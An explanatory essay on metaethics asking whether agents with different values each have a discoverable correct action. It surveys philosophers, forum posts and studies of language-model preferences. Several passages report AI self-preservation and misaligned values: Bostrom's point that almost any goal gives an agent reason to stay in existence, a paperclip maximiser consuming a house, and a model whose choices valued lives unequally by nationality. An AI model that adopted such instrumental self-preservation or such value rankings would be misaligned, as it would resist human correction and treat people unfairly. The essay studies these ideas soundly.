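# Whether agents with different values each have a correct action, and how it could be found

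## What the claim says

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what judgements about right and wrong refer to, and whether any of them are true. One position in metaethics holds that intelligent agents may value different things and that there is still a discoverable fact about what each of them should do. People often think these two ideas are incompatible. An agent here is anything whose wants and beliefs explain how it chooses between actions. People are agents, and so are some animals and perhaps some machines.

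Suppose Anna and Ben inherit their mother's house. Anna wants money to open a bakery, and Ben wants a place where the family can gather every summer. If the claim is true, voting to sell may be the correct action for Anna and the wrong one for Ben, and someone who knew enough about them could work this out without taking a side.

### The two rivals

The claim about Anna and Ben, called the "per-agent position" here, lies between two rival positions. On the universal position, one value system is correct for every agent, whatever that agent wants. On the sceptical position, no value system can be discovered, either for everyone or for any particular agent.

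In *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Roko (2010) stated the universal position as a prediction. On this version, nearly all beings, whether human, alien or artificial, would agree on what the universe ought to be like once they had enough computing power and an accurate picture of the world, and they would then help to bring it about. Roko was responding to a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some things are right or valuable regardless of what any agent wants, while 27.7% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Roko argued that most of those realists mean something much weaker by the term, and that their view predicts nothing an anti-realist would dispute.

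Another LessWrong post, *Questions for Moral Realists*, distinguishes three claims that "realism" can refer to: that moral statements refer to something real, that there is only one true moral standard, and that this standard is rationally binding. Its writer accepts the first and rejects the other two. A philosopher who is a realist only in the first sense can accept the per-agent position, so the survey figure is weak evidence against it.

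It is harder to say who holds the sceptical position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes the two closest views in academic philosophy. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements are not attempts to state truths. For A. J. Ayer, "stealing money is wrong" works like "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgements are attempts to state truths but are never true. Both views concern only moral judgements, so a philosopher can hold either and still accept that there is a fact about what a given thief wants and how the thief could get it. Such a philosopher has rejected the universal position without choosing between the other two.

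Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* makes finer distinctions. Two of its six possibilities belong with the universal position. In one, most intelligent species discover the same facts about what to value and come to share the same values. In the other, such facts exist but only partly motivate each mind, so minds end up with some shared values and some of their own. Two more belong with the per-agent position. In one, there are facts about how to turn raw material such as emotions, drives and circular preferences into proper preferences. In the other, there are no such facts, but each person's reflection on what they want still settles on a stable result.

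In one of the remaining two possibilities, a person's reflection may never settle, and its outcome depends on whether they drank a cup of coffee beforehand. In the other, there are no facts even about what is rational. The coffee case only partly fits the sceptical position, because Wei Dai allows that agents that are already rational would still have real values. The per-agent position would then be true of some agents, conceivably including well-built machines, but false of most people. Wei Dai finds all six possibilities plausible and does not choose among them.

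### Height and the word "objective"

Defenders of the per-agent position usually compare rightness to height. Anna is six feet tall and Ben is not, but height is not a matter of opinion, since anyone who measures Anna, including Ben, will get the same result. Defenders likewise read "selling is right for Anna" as a description of Anna. Everyone who checks it properly should reach the same answer, even though selling is wrong for Ben. Rightness would be subjective if selling were right in Anna's opinion and wrong in Ben's, and no further fact made either opinion correct.

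Much of the disagreement over whether such rightness is "objective" arises because people use the word sometimes to mean "measurable" and sometimes to mean "the same for everybody." On the per-agent view, values are like height, which is measurable but differs from person to person. Calling values "subjective" because they differ can lead people to conclude wrongly that there is nothing to measure.

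Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, gave a more exact version of the idea in *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008). He points out that a building is on the left or right side of a road only relative to a direction of travel. Once somebody names the direction, all observers agree. Some words stand for functions that need two inputs, as addition does. If a programmer gives addition only the number 2, the result is a function that adds 2 to whatever comes next. Yudkowsky's own example is attractiveness, which needs an admirer as well as someone to admire. "Right" can be treated the same way, as a function of an agent and an action. With Anna filled in as the agent, the result is a fixed rule for grading actions, which Ben can apply as well as Anna can.

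In academic philosophy, Railton (1986) similarly argues in *Moral Realism* that moral properties are "objective, though relational", and that general criteria of assessment can still imply that no one kind of life suits everybody. His view supports the idea that facts can depend on who is involved, but he does not equate what is morally right with what serves the agent's own values. He also accepts that a rational agent may have no reason to obey a moral demand that applies to it.

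Critics answer that the height comparison leaves out a condition. They say that selling is right *given Anna's values*, and that without this condition the sentence has no truth value until somebody supplies a set of values to judge by. Defenders reply that "right for Anna" already means "right according to Anna's values", or more carefully, according to the values she would have once she had made them consistent on reflection. Both sides therefore accept that selling is right given Anna's values, and to that extent they differ only over wording. Two questions remain. One is whether Anna's values could themselves be wrong, as a supporter of the universal position will say they could. No definition of "right for Anna" can rule this out. The other is whether defenders are entitled to replace the values Anna has with values she might come to have, as they do when they add "consistent on reflection".

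One commenter on Roko's post objected that an objective morality would determine what people should do regardless of what they want, whereas the per-agent position only describes how they can satisfy their values. The commenter called that decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's aims and beliefs. A defender can give up the word "morality" and keep the claim, which is about what each agent should do, although people dispute whose values "should" refers to.

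Another objection is that rightness, unlike height, concerns what people do to one another, so one person's values cannot settle it. Defenders reply that other people's wishes are part of the state of the world, which anyone working out Anna's correct action has to take into account. Ben's attachment to the house therefore counts, but how much it counts depends on how much Anna cares about Ben. An action can also be correct for Anna even if Ben dislikes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two arrested partners are each better off testifying whatever the other does. Each wants the other to keep silent, but on the standard analysis each must admit that the other should testify.

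The comparison with height shows that the per-agent position is coherent, but not that it is true. People agree on what height is and how to measure it, whereas there is no agreed way to measure values and some doubt about what such a method would measure.

### The basic terms

A terminal value, or end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value, or means, is something it wants because it leads to something else it wants. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who pockets the car keys to drive to a supermarket and buy chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, the person takes the keys out again, because they were only a means of getting it. Chocolate is the usual example of an end, though the LessWrong reference page *terminal vs instrumental* adds that the eater must approve of enjoying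 it, which someone on a diet may not.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a preferred outcome has a higher number. Yudkowsky's illustration is a man deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. He believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together:

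- with penicillin, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- without penicillin, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

He gives her the drug. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would refuse, but his utility function would be unchanged.

Stated values are what an agent says it values when asked. Revealed preferences are the ranking of options that would explain its actual choices. If a man tells his doctor that health comes first but buys a pastry every morning, his stated value conflicts with his revealed preference for the pastry. A policy is the full rule for what an agent does in each situation. A commuter's policy might be to cycle on dry days, take the bus in the rain and walk if the bus drivers strike. Walking is part of the policy even if the drivers never strike, so a diary of the commuter's journeys might not include it.

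Writers on these questions often test their ideas on a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips in existence. Steel and electricity have instrumental value for it. Although its values are its own, they apply to everything in the world, and it would turn Anna and Ben's house into paperclips. If it learned everything about Ben's love of the house, that knowledge would matter to it only as far as it affected the supply of paperclips. On the per-agent position, making paperclips is still the correct action for the machine, and stopping it may well be the correct action for Ben.

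The paperclip maximiser is an easy case because whoever imagines it also decides what it values. Nobody specifies people's values in this way, and Yudkowsky says that people do not know their own values and can discover them only through an error-prone search. In the wiki entry *Terminal Value*, last updated in 2014, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek warn that nobody knows how well the concept of a terminal value applies to living things.

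### A fact that the evidence cannot fix

A question is determinate if it has one true answer, whether or not anyone can find it. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if an unlimited supply of that evidence would be enough to work out its value. A question can be determinate even when the available evidence can't identify the answer. Suppose a traveller puts two locked suitcases on a scale together and it reads 30 kilograms. Each suitcase has a definite weight, but they could weigh 12 and 18 kilograms, or 20 and 10. Weighing the pair a thousand more times would still identify only the total. If the traveller takes one suitcase off, a single new reading settles both weights, so what is identifiable depends on the kind of evidence allowed.

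People's choices depend on both what they want and what they believe, so a choice alone may not reveal either. A woman who leaves her umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or she may expect a dry day. Asking her could help, provided she knows the answer and gives it honestly. Formal proofs show that this kind of ambiguity can remain no matter how much behaviour an observer sees.

Other questions have no answer to find. Hamlet has no blood type to discover, for example, because Shakespeare never gave him one. Some questions about values may be like this. Someone who has never considered whether they would rather lose their sight or their hearing may have a preference that careful questioning would reveal, or may not have one yet. Railton thinks nobody can know before inquiry how far moral judgements can be settled, and the same caution seems right for a single agent's values.

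### Four parts of the claim

The per-agent position is really four claims, and each can fail while those before it hold.

1. Agents' values differ. This is false if all agents that learned enough would come to want the same things, as in Roko's strong version of the universal position. Anna and Ben would still each have a correct action, but a single standard would fix both.
2. Each agent's values are a matter of fact. This is false of Ben if reflection leads him to one view on Monday and another on Tuesday, and nothing makes either of them his real view.
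3. Somebody could find that fact out. This is false if Ben's values are as definite as the weight of a suitcase, but all the evidence anyone could gather fits two different accounts of them.
4. The fact settles an action. Anna's values might be fully known and still give no verdict between selling now and selling next year. And if no decision theory is better than the rest, which is part of Wei Dai's last possibility, the same values and beliefs might support different choices.

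The sceptical claim that "no value system is discoverable" is ambiguous. It would be true of Ben if he had no definite values, or if he had them but no evidence could reveal them. If the problem is the evidence, a new kind of evidence might solve it. But if Ben has no definite values, more evidence about him won't help, and he may simply have to make up his mind.

An investigator can look for the correct action for a particular agent in roughly the following order. The investigator first checks whether the values of intelligent agents differ, because if they don't, there is no need to study each agent separately. The next step is to choose a standard, which could be the agent's current values, the values it would have after some improvement, or something outside the agent. The investigator can then record what the agent says and chooses, separate its values from its false beliefs and mistakes,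 distinguish its ends from its means, and resolve any remaining conflicts or gaps. Finally, the investigator combines the resulting values with the facts of the agent's situation to work out what it should do.

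## Checking whether intelligent agents' values really differ

Two people with the same terminal values can act differently because one knows something the other does not, or because their circumstances differ. Anna and Ben vote differently on the house, but an investigator has to rule out both explanations before concluding that their values differ.

### Differences that disappear with information

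The philosopher Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, illustrates the distinction with democracy. Suppose a woman supports democracy because she thinks it leads to more pleasure and less pain than other systems. Her opponent may want the same thing but think that democracy fails to produce it. In that case, evidence about how democracies perform could end the disagreement. It could not if the opponent wanted national glory for its own sake and cared nothing for pleasure or pain.

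The test is to give both agents the same information and see whether they still disagree. In one version of the inheritance case, nobody knows why Anna votes to sell the house and Ben votes to keep it. Ben expects the house to double in value. Anna has seen a surveyor's report that says the foundations are sinking, and she shows it to him. If Ben then votes to sell, they had disagreed about facts about the house rather than about what matters.

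If Ben believes the report and still wants to keep the house, the investigator compares his circumstances with Anna's. Perhaps Anna has debts to pay by spring and Ben has savings. If Ben would keep the house even with Anna's debts, and Anna would sell even with Ben's savings, their terminal values probably differ.

Agents can also act alike while having different values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that some means are useful for almost any end. For example, an agent with plans for the future usually has a reason to stay in existence, whether or not it cares about its own survival. A paperclip maximiser and a children's charity might both save money and guard their offices while having no terminal value in common.

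### Possible, common and lasting differences

The claim that agents' values differ can mean that agents with different terminal values could exist, that many existing agents have different terminal values, or that the differences would remain after ideal reflection. Ideal reflection here means learning every relevant fact, correcting every mistake in reasoning and making one's values consistent.

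A coherent description of one agent with unusual values is enough to show that such agents are possible. Finding out whether they are common takes surveys and observation. Nobody can observe ideal reflection, so the evidence about it is indirect and consists mostly of arguments about what reasoning can change.

Humans provide some evidence that intelligent agents' values often differ. Smith (2024) observes in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that people want very different things for their own sake, and they do so without any obvious inconsistency. But humans are only a small part of the range of possible minds. Bostrom points out that the brains of the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill were nearly identical in structure, however different the two seem to us. He also expects that an intelligent alien would care about things like food, injury and offspring, because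 evolution would have shaped it, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

The claim that intelligent agents' values differ can mean several things, which are easy to confuse. A paperclip maximiser is possible, so intelligent agents don't all have to share our values, but most of them still might. Likewise, Anna and Ben may disagree today but agree after enough reflection.

### The case that almost any values are possible

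Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* defends the view that for any argument, however convincing people find it, some possible mind would reject it. He first argues that if a mind is anything a trillion bits can specify, there are about two to the power of a trillion possible minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This proves little by itself, because a claim about infinitely many things can still be true. For example, no even number above 2 is prime. Similarly, if accepting a certain argument were part of what it takes to be a mind, every possible mind would accept it, however many there were.

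His stronger argument describes how to build a mind that rejects an argument another mind accepts. Suppose a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at the right moment and changes the output to −3 volts. The laws of physics allow this, however good the argument is.

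This reasoning assumes that whether an argument motivates an agent depends on how the agent is built. People who reject this assumption usually imagine that every mind contains a core of reason that can overrule the rest of it. Yudkowsky calls this core a ghost. He accepts that a machine could review its own code and reject parts of it, but says that whatever does the reviewing is also code that somebody wrote.

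In the comments, a self-described moral realist replied that an AI that knew enough about human moral opinions might work out who was right. Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgement and where it would come from. The commenter answered that if people could already identify the code, the AI would not be smarter than they are. This may be true, but it gives no reason to expect machines with different code to make the same judgement.

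A better reply for the realist is that a claim can be true even if some minds will never accept it. Yudkowsky's example of drawing balls from a barrel supports this. After four red balls and one white, a common rule of probability gives (4 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 5/7, as the chance that the next ball is red. A mind with different starting assumptions can follow the laws of probability just as strictly and get 2/7. The barrel still contains a definite share of red balls. A realist can say that a mind which rejects a sound moral argument is a bad judge of morality, just as the second mind may be a bad judge of what is in the barrel. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that minds with different values are possible, but not that their differences would remain after ideal reflection.

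Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, his term for a terminal value. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use to count grains of sand as well as to cure diseases. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

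The thesis also depends on the premise that becoming more intelligent would not by itself force an agent to take on new ends. David Hume's theory of motivation would support this premise, because Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any belief that motivates on its own, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Its makers might even design it to be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

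Critics have answers to each of these suggestions. Someone who craves a drug might lose the craving if they became much more intelligent, so an overriding desire might not last. If moral truths exist and move everyone who understands them, a highly intelligent agent seems unlikely to miss them. It is hard to see how anything could look for means to an end without having something like a desire.

Bostrom's best defence is to separate intelligence from full rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man might still be excellent at planning. In the same way, a brilliant planner might lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. The defence works because it limits the thesis to skill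 in planning and leaves open what a fully rational agent would want.

### The case that reason brings values together

Smith argued in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* that something is desirable only if everyone whose desires could withstand reasoned criticism would want it. He meant every possible agent, not just everyone alive. If all living people happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be accidental, and people in some other possible world might all agree on something else. Smith expected reasoners to converge because they would keep testing their moral principles against particular cases. As their beliefs about what is desirable improved, their desires would change to match.

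Smith now says this argument failed. He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each starts from different moral convictions, carefully studies the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up as a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they produce overall. Shcanlon ends up as a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could not reasonably reject. To say which of them reasoned badly, Smith would already need to know which conclusion was right. He had once tried to blame such cases on groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he could not define either without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share.

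Smith's newer argument has a more modest conclusion. It starts from the idea that some kinds of things have a built-in standard. For example, we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without approving of parasites. Smith thinks we can likewise rank agents by how reliably they do what they have most reason to do.

An agent's success is fragile if the agent could later undermine it or if other agents could interfere. A man who drinks heavily at thirty may leave himself unable to do what he most wants at sixty, and a stronger neighbour could ruin his plans. Smith concludes that ideal agents would all share two intrinsic desires. They would want every agent to be able to satisfy its desires and learn how to do so, and not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities.

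Followers of Hume can answer that a standard for good agents need not matter to any particular agent. A paperclip maximiser could admit to being a poor example of an agent and go on making paperclips. It could also protect its plans by overpowering everyone else. Smith replies that an agent which relies on being the strongest will fail in situations where it isn't. He also finds it paradoxical that an agent must have certain desires to be ideal, yet can't be criticised for lacking them.

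Smith's reply explains why an agent benefits when *others* do not want to interfere with it. It is less clear why the agent must itself want not to interfere with them. He also says he has shown only that his account of an ideal agent is better than the Humean one, not that it is the best available.

Smith and Bostrom could both be right, because a brilliant planner need not be an ideal agent in Smith's sense. Even if Smith's argument succeeds completely, ideal agents' values could still differ widely. He accepts that these agents might lead very different lives, depending on what else they wanted, and that his argument does little to establish how much weight their shared desires carry. Anna could still want her bakery and Ben his family summers, but both would also want not to interfere with each other.

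Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes a looser kind of convergence. On two of its options, most intelligent beings discover moral facts and are at least partly moved by them. Wei Dai compares these facts with facts about which decision theory to use, and suggests that a species able to build an intergalactic civilisation would tend to discover both. Paperclip maximisers would occasionally appear, but they would remain rare or be taken over by more sophisticated minds. These options only concern "most" beings, so neither Yudkowsky's grey man nor the orthogonality thesis refutes them. Wei Dai also excludes agreement reached by bargaining, since agents can make a deal without coming to value the same things.

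Yudkowsky replied under the post that we already know enough to reject the idea of facts that motivate every mind that knows them. He thinks people who believe in such facts mistake a fact's effect on them for a property of the fact. This works against a claim about every possible mind, but Wei Dai's claim is weaker. A more serious problem is that most species might share values for some other reason.

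One commenter suggested evolution as such a reason. Another proposed that evolution could reveal moral facts the same way it reveals physical ones. The comparison seems weak, because an animal that misjudges a distance may fall to its death, while it is unclear what would happen to one that misjudged right and wrong. If we ever met many civilisations with similar values, we would still have to work out whether they had reasoned their way to the same truth or merely evolved under similar pressures.

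### Evidence from language models

A smaller version of the same problem arises with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable. They showed 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which outcome in each pair the model preferred. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, in case the order affected the answer.

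They then looked for the utilities that best explained each model's answers. Their method treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one answer to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 1. The model should then choose x about 84% of the time.

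The researchers compared pairs of models by the cosine similarity of their utilities, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers are in proportion and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers also compared each model with the four models with the closest scores, and the spread in their utilities shrank as scores rose. They call this pattern "utility convergence".

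*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) questions how much these preferences tell us, pointing out that Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences. It cites research by Huang and colleagues in which models' stated values were almost identical, and far more alike than people's, but often didn't match the models' behaviour. The convergence may therefore lie partly in what models say they prefer.

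*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. This shows that each model's answers are consistent with one another, but not that different models agree. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

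Other research has found large differences between models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, also described a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). The researchers scored all twelve models' answers on this scale.

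At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models' answers diverged widely on more than 70,000. The larger figure is less striking than it looks, because twelve models form 66 pairs and disagreement within any one pair was enough for a request to count. On requests that produced high disagreement, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. Some other values, such as business effectiveness, showed no clear division between companies.

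These findings are compatible with utility convergence. Mazeika and colleagues compared preferences across a broad list of outcomes, while Zhang and colleagues looked for hard choices. Two models could agree that a death is worse than a lost pet and still disagree about how frank to be with a user in a hurry.

Some of the disagreements may also be only apparent. Claude 4 Opus refused many more biology questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, mainly because Anthropic had attached a separate safety filter to Opus, which is closer to a difference in circumstances than in values. Models can also interpret the same rule differently. Zhang and colleagues asked three models whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, and any two agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. One answer was a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3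 accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that the omissions made it inaccurate.

The similarity between models' values is weak evidence that reason leads agents to the same values, because developers train the models on much of the same human writing. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this overlap causes the convergence. Two pupils who copy from one textbook will give the same answers, even where the textbook is wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that either of them worked the answers out. A model that has absorbed more of this writing is also likely to score higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, so the rise in similarity with MMLU scores could come from either better reasoning or greater exposure to the same text.

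Some of the preferences are also hard to attribute to careful reflection. For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The differences between companies' models are also weak evidence that values would remain different under reflection, since Zhang and colleagues suggest that these differences may come from the training data or each company's rules. It would be more informative to train models to have different values, then give them the same information and plenty of opportunity to reason and argue. If their preferences moved closer together without further training towards a common target, shared training would be a less convincing explanation of why they did.

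## Deciding whose values set the standard

Even after an investigator has found that Anna and Ben want different things, the question "What should Anna do?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies a standard. Anna should sell the house if the standard is what she wants today, but perhaps she should keep it if the standard is what she would want after a year of reflection. If some standard applies to everyone whatever they want, it might require her to give her share to a hospital. These answers don't contradict each other, because each relies on a different standard.

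This doesn't mean that any standard will do. Some philosophers think that only one is correct and that an investigator has to discover it, while others think that none is. Two imagined cases help show what each side is committed to. Parfit described a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays ("Future Tuesday Indifference"). Sharon Street borrowed from Allan Gibbard an imagined version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, his desires are consistent, and no amount of reflection would change them.

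### The agent's own values

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic argument for judging agents by their own values in his 1979 essay "Internal and External Reasons". He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. He called such reasons internal. External reasons would apply to a person regardless of their motives, and Williams doubted that any exist.

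A person's internal reasons can differ from what the person feels like doing. In Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to drink it, but he doesn't. Williams also counted loyalties, projects and habits of feeling among a person's motives, and imagination as part of deliberation. Anna could therefore have a reason to keep the house that she doesn't know about, if imagining her first summer without the house would change her mind.

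Williams argued that if someone acts for a reason, the reason should help to explain why they acted. If nothing in Anna's motives could ever lead her to keep the house, a supposed reason to keep it could never explain her doing so. Williams suspected that people who insist she has such a reason are bluffing.

Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, agrees that Anna's reasons depend on what she cares about, but thinks Williams's version of this view needs revision. Mark Schroeder's example shows one difficulty. Nate hates parties, except for successful surprise parties in his honour, and one is waiting for him in the next room. He has a reason to go in, but he can't act on it, because learning of it would spoil the surprise. On Sobel's version, a reason must depend on what the agent cares about, but it need not be able to move the agent to act.

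Street reaches a similar position from a different starting point. Her constructivism holds that facts about reasons come from valuing and do not exist before it. Roughly, Anna has a reason to sell quickly if her belief that she has one would hold up if checked against the rest of her values, given the ordinary facts. Suppose a quick sale would cheat Ben, and fairness to Ben matters more to Anna than speed. Her belief then fails the test, which uses only her own values.

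The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the general form of views like these "idealising subjectivism". It holds that something is valuable for an agent if, and because, the agent would value it after some specified improvement, such as learning all the facts and thinking for as long as it takes. An idealising subjectivist thinks that things are good for Anna because she would value them if she were ideally informed. Someone who believes in values independent of anyone's wants could agree that an ideally informed Anna would value the right things, but would say that she values them because they are good.

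Idealising subjectivism allows people to be wrong about what they should do without requiring any values outside them. It also raises the hard problem of which improvement to use and how to carry it out. Sobel suggests requiring the improvement to bring out what the agent already cares about. Counting only the desires people have while wearing a hat would be arbitrary, even though it would not favour any particular good. People's attitudes to things as they really are, and not as they falsely imagine them, seem a much better guide to what they care about.

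### A standard that does not depend on wants

Parfit rejected this approach in his 2011 book *On What Matters*. His objectivism holds that our reasons come from facts about the things we might want or do, not from our wanting them. For example, agony gives people a reason to avoid it because of what it feels like.

He supported this with what he called the Agony Argument:

1. Suppose a man knows that some future event would cause him agony. He knows all the relevant facts and has deliberated perfectly, but he has no desire to avoid the agony, and avoiding it would not help him get anything else he wants.
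2. If all reasons come from the agent's desires, he has no reason to avoid it.
3. Everyone has a reason to avoid future agony.
4. Therefore, not all reasons come from the agent's desires.

A subjectivist can reject the third step, or can argue that such a man is impossible because a state nobody wanted to escape would not be agony. Parfit answered that the man could want a pain to stop while he feels it without wanting, today, to avoid a pain next month. If he is right, subjectivists have to reject the third step, which most people find hard to do.

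Objectivists also have difficulty explaining how we know truths about reasons. Parfit compared these truths to those of mathematics, which nobody learns by experiment, but Street asks how evolved creatures could have come to know them. Her argument, as set out in the Harvard course notes *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. She thinks this leaves objectivists with a dilemma. If natural selection shaped our values independently of the truths about reasons, we would need remarkable luck for the two to match. If it steered us towards those truths, objectivists must explain how knowing them helped our ancestors to survive. Street prefers the simpler explanation that parents who felt they had a reason to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not they really had one.

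In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Selim Berker (2014) grants that evolution may have profoundly shaped our judgements about reasons, but argues that for the most part nothing follows about what ultimately makes those judgements true. This seems right, because where a belief came from is a different question from what would make it true. But Street's argument can weaken an objectivist's confidence in particular judgements, even if it doesn't refute objectivism. That is a serious loss for an investigator, who can't work out what Anna should do from a standard that nobody can reliably consult.

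### One fixed meaning of "right"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, tries to keep the firmness of an independent standard without the kind of facts Parfit believed in. He starts with a child on a railway track and a switch that would stop the train. If it is right to flip the switch, it is also right to pull a string that flips it, and to press a button that pulls the string, so "should" passes backwards from an outcome to the actions that lead to it.

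A simple planning machine could work the same way. It would search forwards from its available actions and mark every situation it could reach. It would also search backwards from situations in which the child lives and mark everything that leads to them. When the two sets of marks overlapped, the machine would have a plan. For this machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living".

One commenter objected that "should" doesn't always pass backwards. If the only way to press the button is to shoot someone so that they fall on it, perhaps nobody should press it. Yudkowsky replied that wrongness also passes backwards from the shooting, and can outweigh the rightness from saving the child.

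Yudkowsky argues that for humans, "should" stands for a much longer computation. It covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else, including the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Everybody uses this computation, though nobody can write it down. It is still fixed, and the word "right" refers to it.

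In the terms of *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, the word "right" already has the agent filled in. If somebody gave Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because "right" doesn't mean whatever his brain favours at the time. He compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. A group of 17 objects leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, even though no object has a remainder attached to it.

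A paperclip maximiser would use a different computation. Making paperclips would be right-for-it, in the sense that its own computation favours paperclips, but not *right*. The machine could understand this perfectly and still make paperclips, because what "right" refers to does not motivate it.

Several readers replied that this is relativism under another name. One asked how a person with a different idea of "right" could be wrong in any sense beyond disagreeing with Yudkowsky's values. Another imagined two fully informed people, Bob and Sally. Bob's computation amounts to satisfying as many preferences as possible, and Sally's to following rules that every rational agent could will. Both computations are fixed, but that doesn't help decide between them. A third reader thought the post only restated an old dispute in more scientific language, because it left open whether the standard is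 one ideal computation or each person's own.

The charge of relativism is unfair on one point. An ordinary relativist thinks that if a society came to approve of killing, killing would become right in that society. Yudkowsky denies this, as the example of the pill shows. His view is still relative in another way, because a speaker's nature determines which computation the word "right" refers to. Carlsmith points out that the paperclip maximiser can truly claim about its own word whatever humans can truly claim about theirs. If humans and the maximiser both wanted an empty planet and refused to compromise, a neutral observer would see the same kind of fight as one between a machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants staples.

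Street uses a similar possibility against realists. Another community could use "good" for a different property, and she thinks nothing independent of both communities' attitudes would decide whose use was better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to a book by Timothy Williamson, endorses Williamson's answer. Two groups who mean different things by a word may not be disagreeing, but both may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. Their attitudes determine only what they are talking about. Yudkowsky can use this answer to show that "making paperclips is not right" can be an objective truth, but it gives no reason to care about rightness instead of whatever the machine's word refers to.

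Whether Anna and Ben mean the same thing by "right" depends on whether people share one computation. Yudkowsky thinks there is good reason to hope that human values largely overlap, because human brains are so alike. If he is right, Anna and Ben may be arguing about the same thing, and at least one of them may be mistaken. If he is wrong, each of them uses "right" for something different, as Bob and Sally do.

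### No correct standard

One reader of *The Meaning of Right* denied that there are any moral imperatives. He wrote that if someone could prove he would devote his life to cleaning outhouses after hearing every argument, he would conclude that something was wrong with the version of himself who had heard them: "He's not in charge, I am." His example also challenges idealising subjectivism, because it is not obvious why a person as they are now should obey the person they would become.

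Bart Streumer defends a more thorough scepticism in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017). He argues that every judgement about what anyone should do, or has a reason to do, is false. J. L. Mackie had already argued that objective moral requirements would be unlike anything else we know of. A thorough sceptic is just as suspicious of the claim that you should take the means to your ends. On this view, if the man with the bottle of petrol drinks it, he is mistaken about what is in the bottle, but there is nothing he should have done instead.

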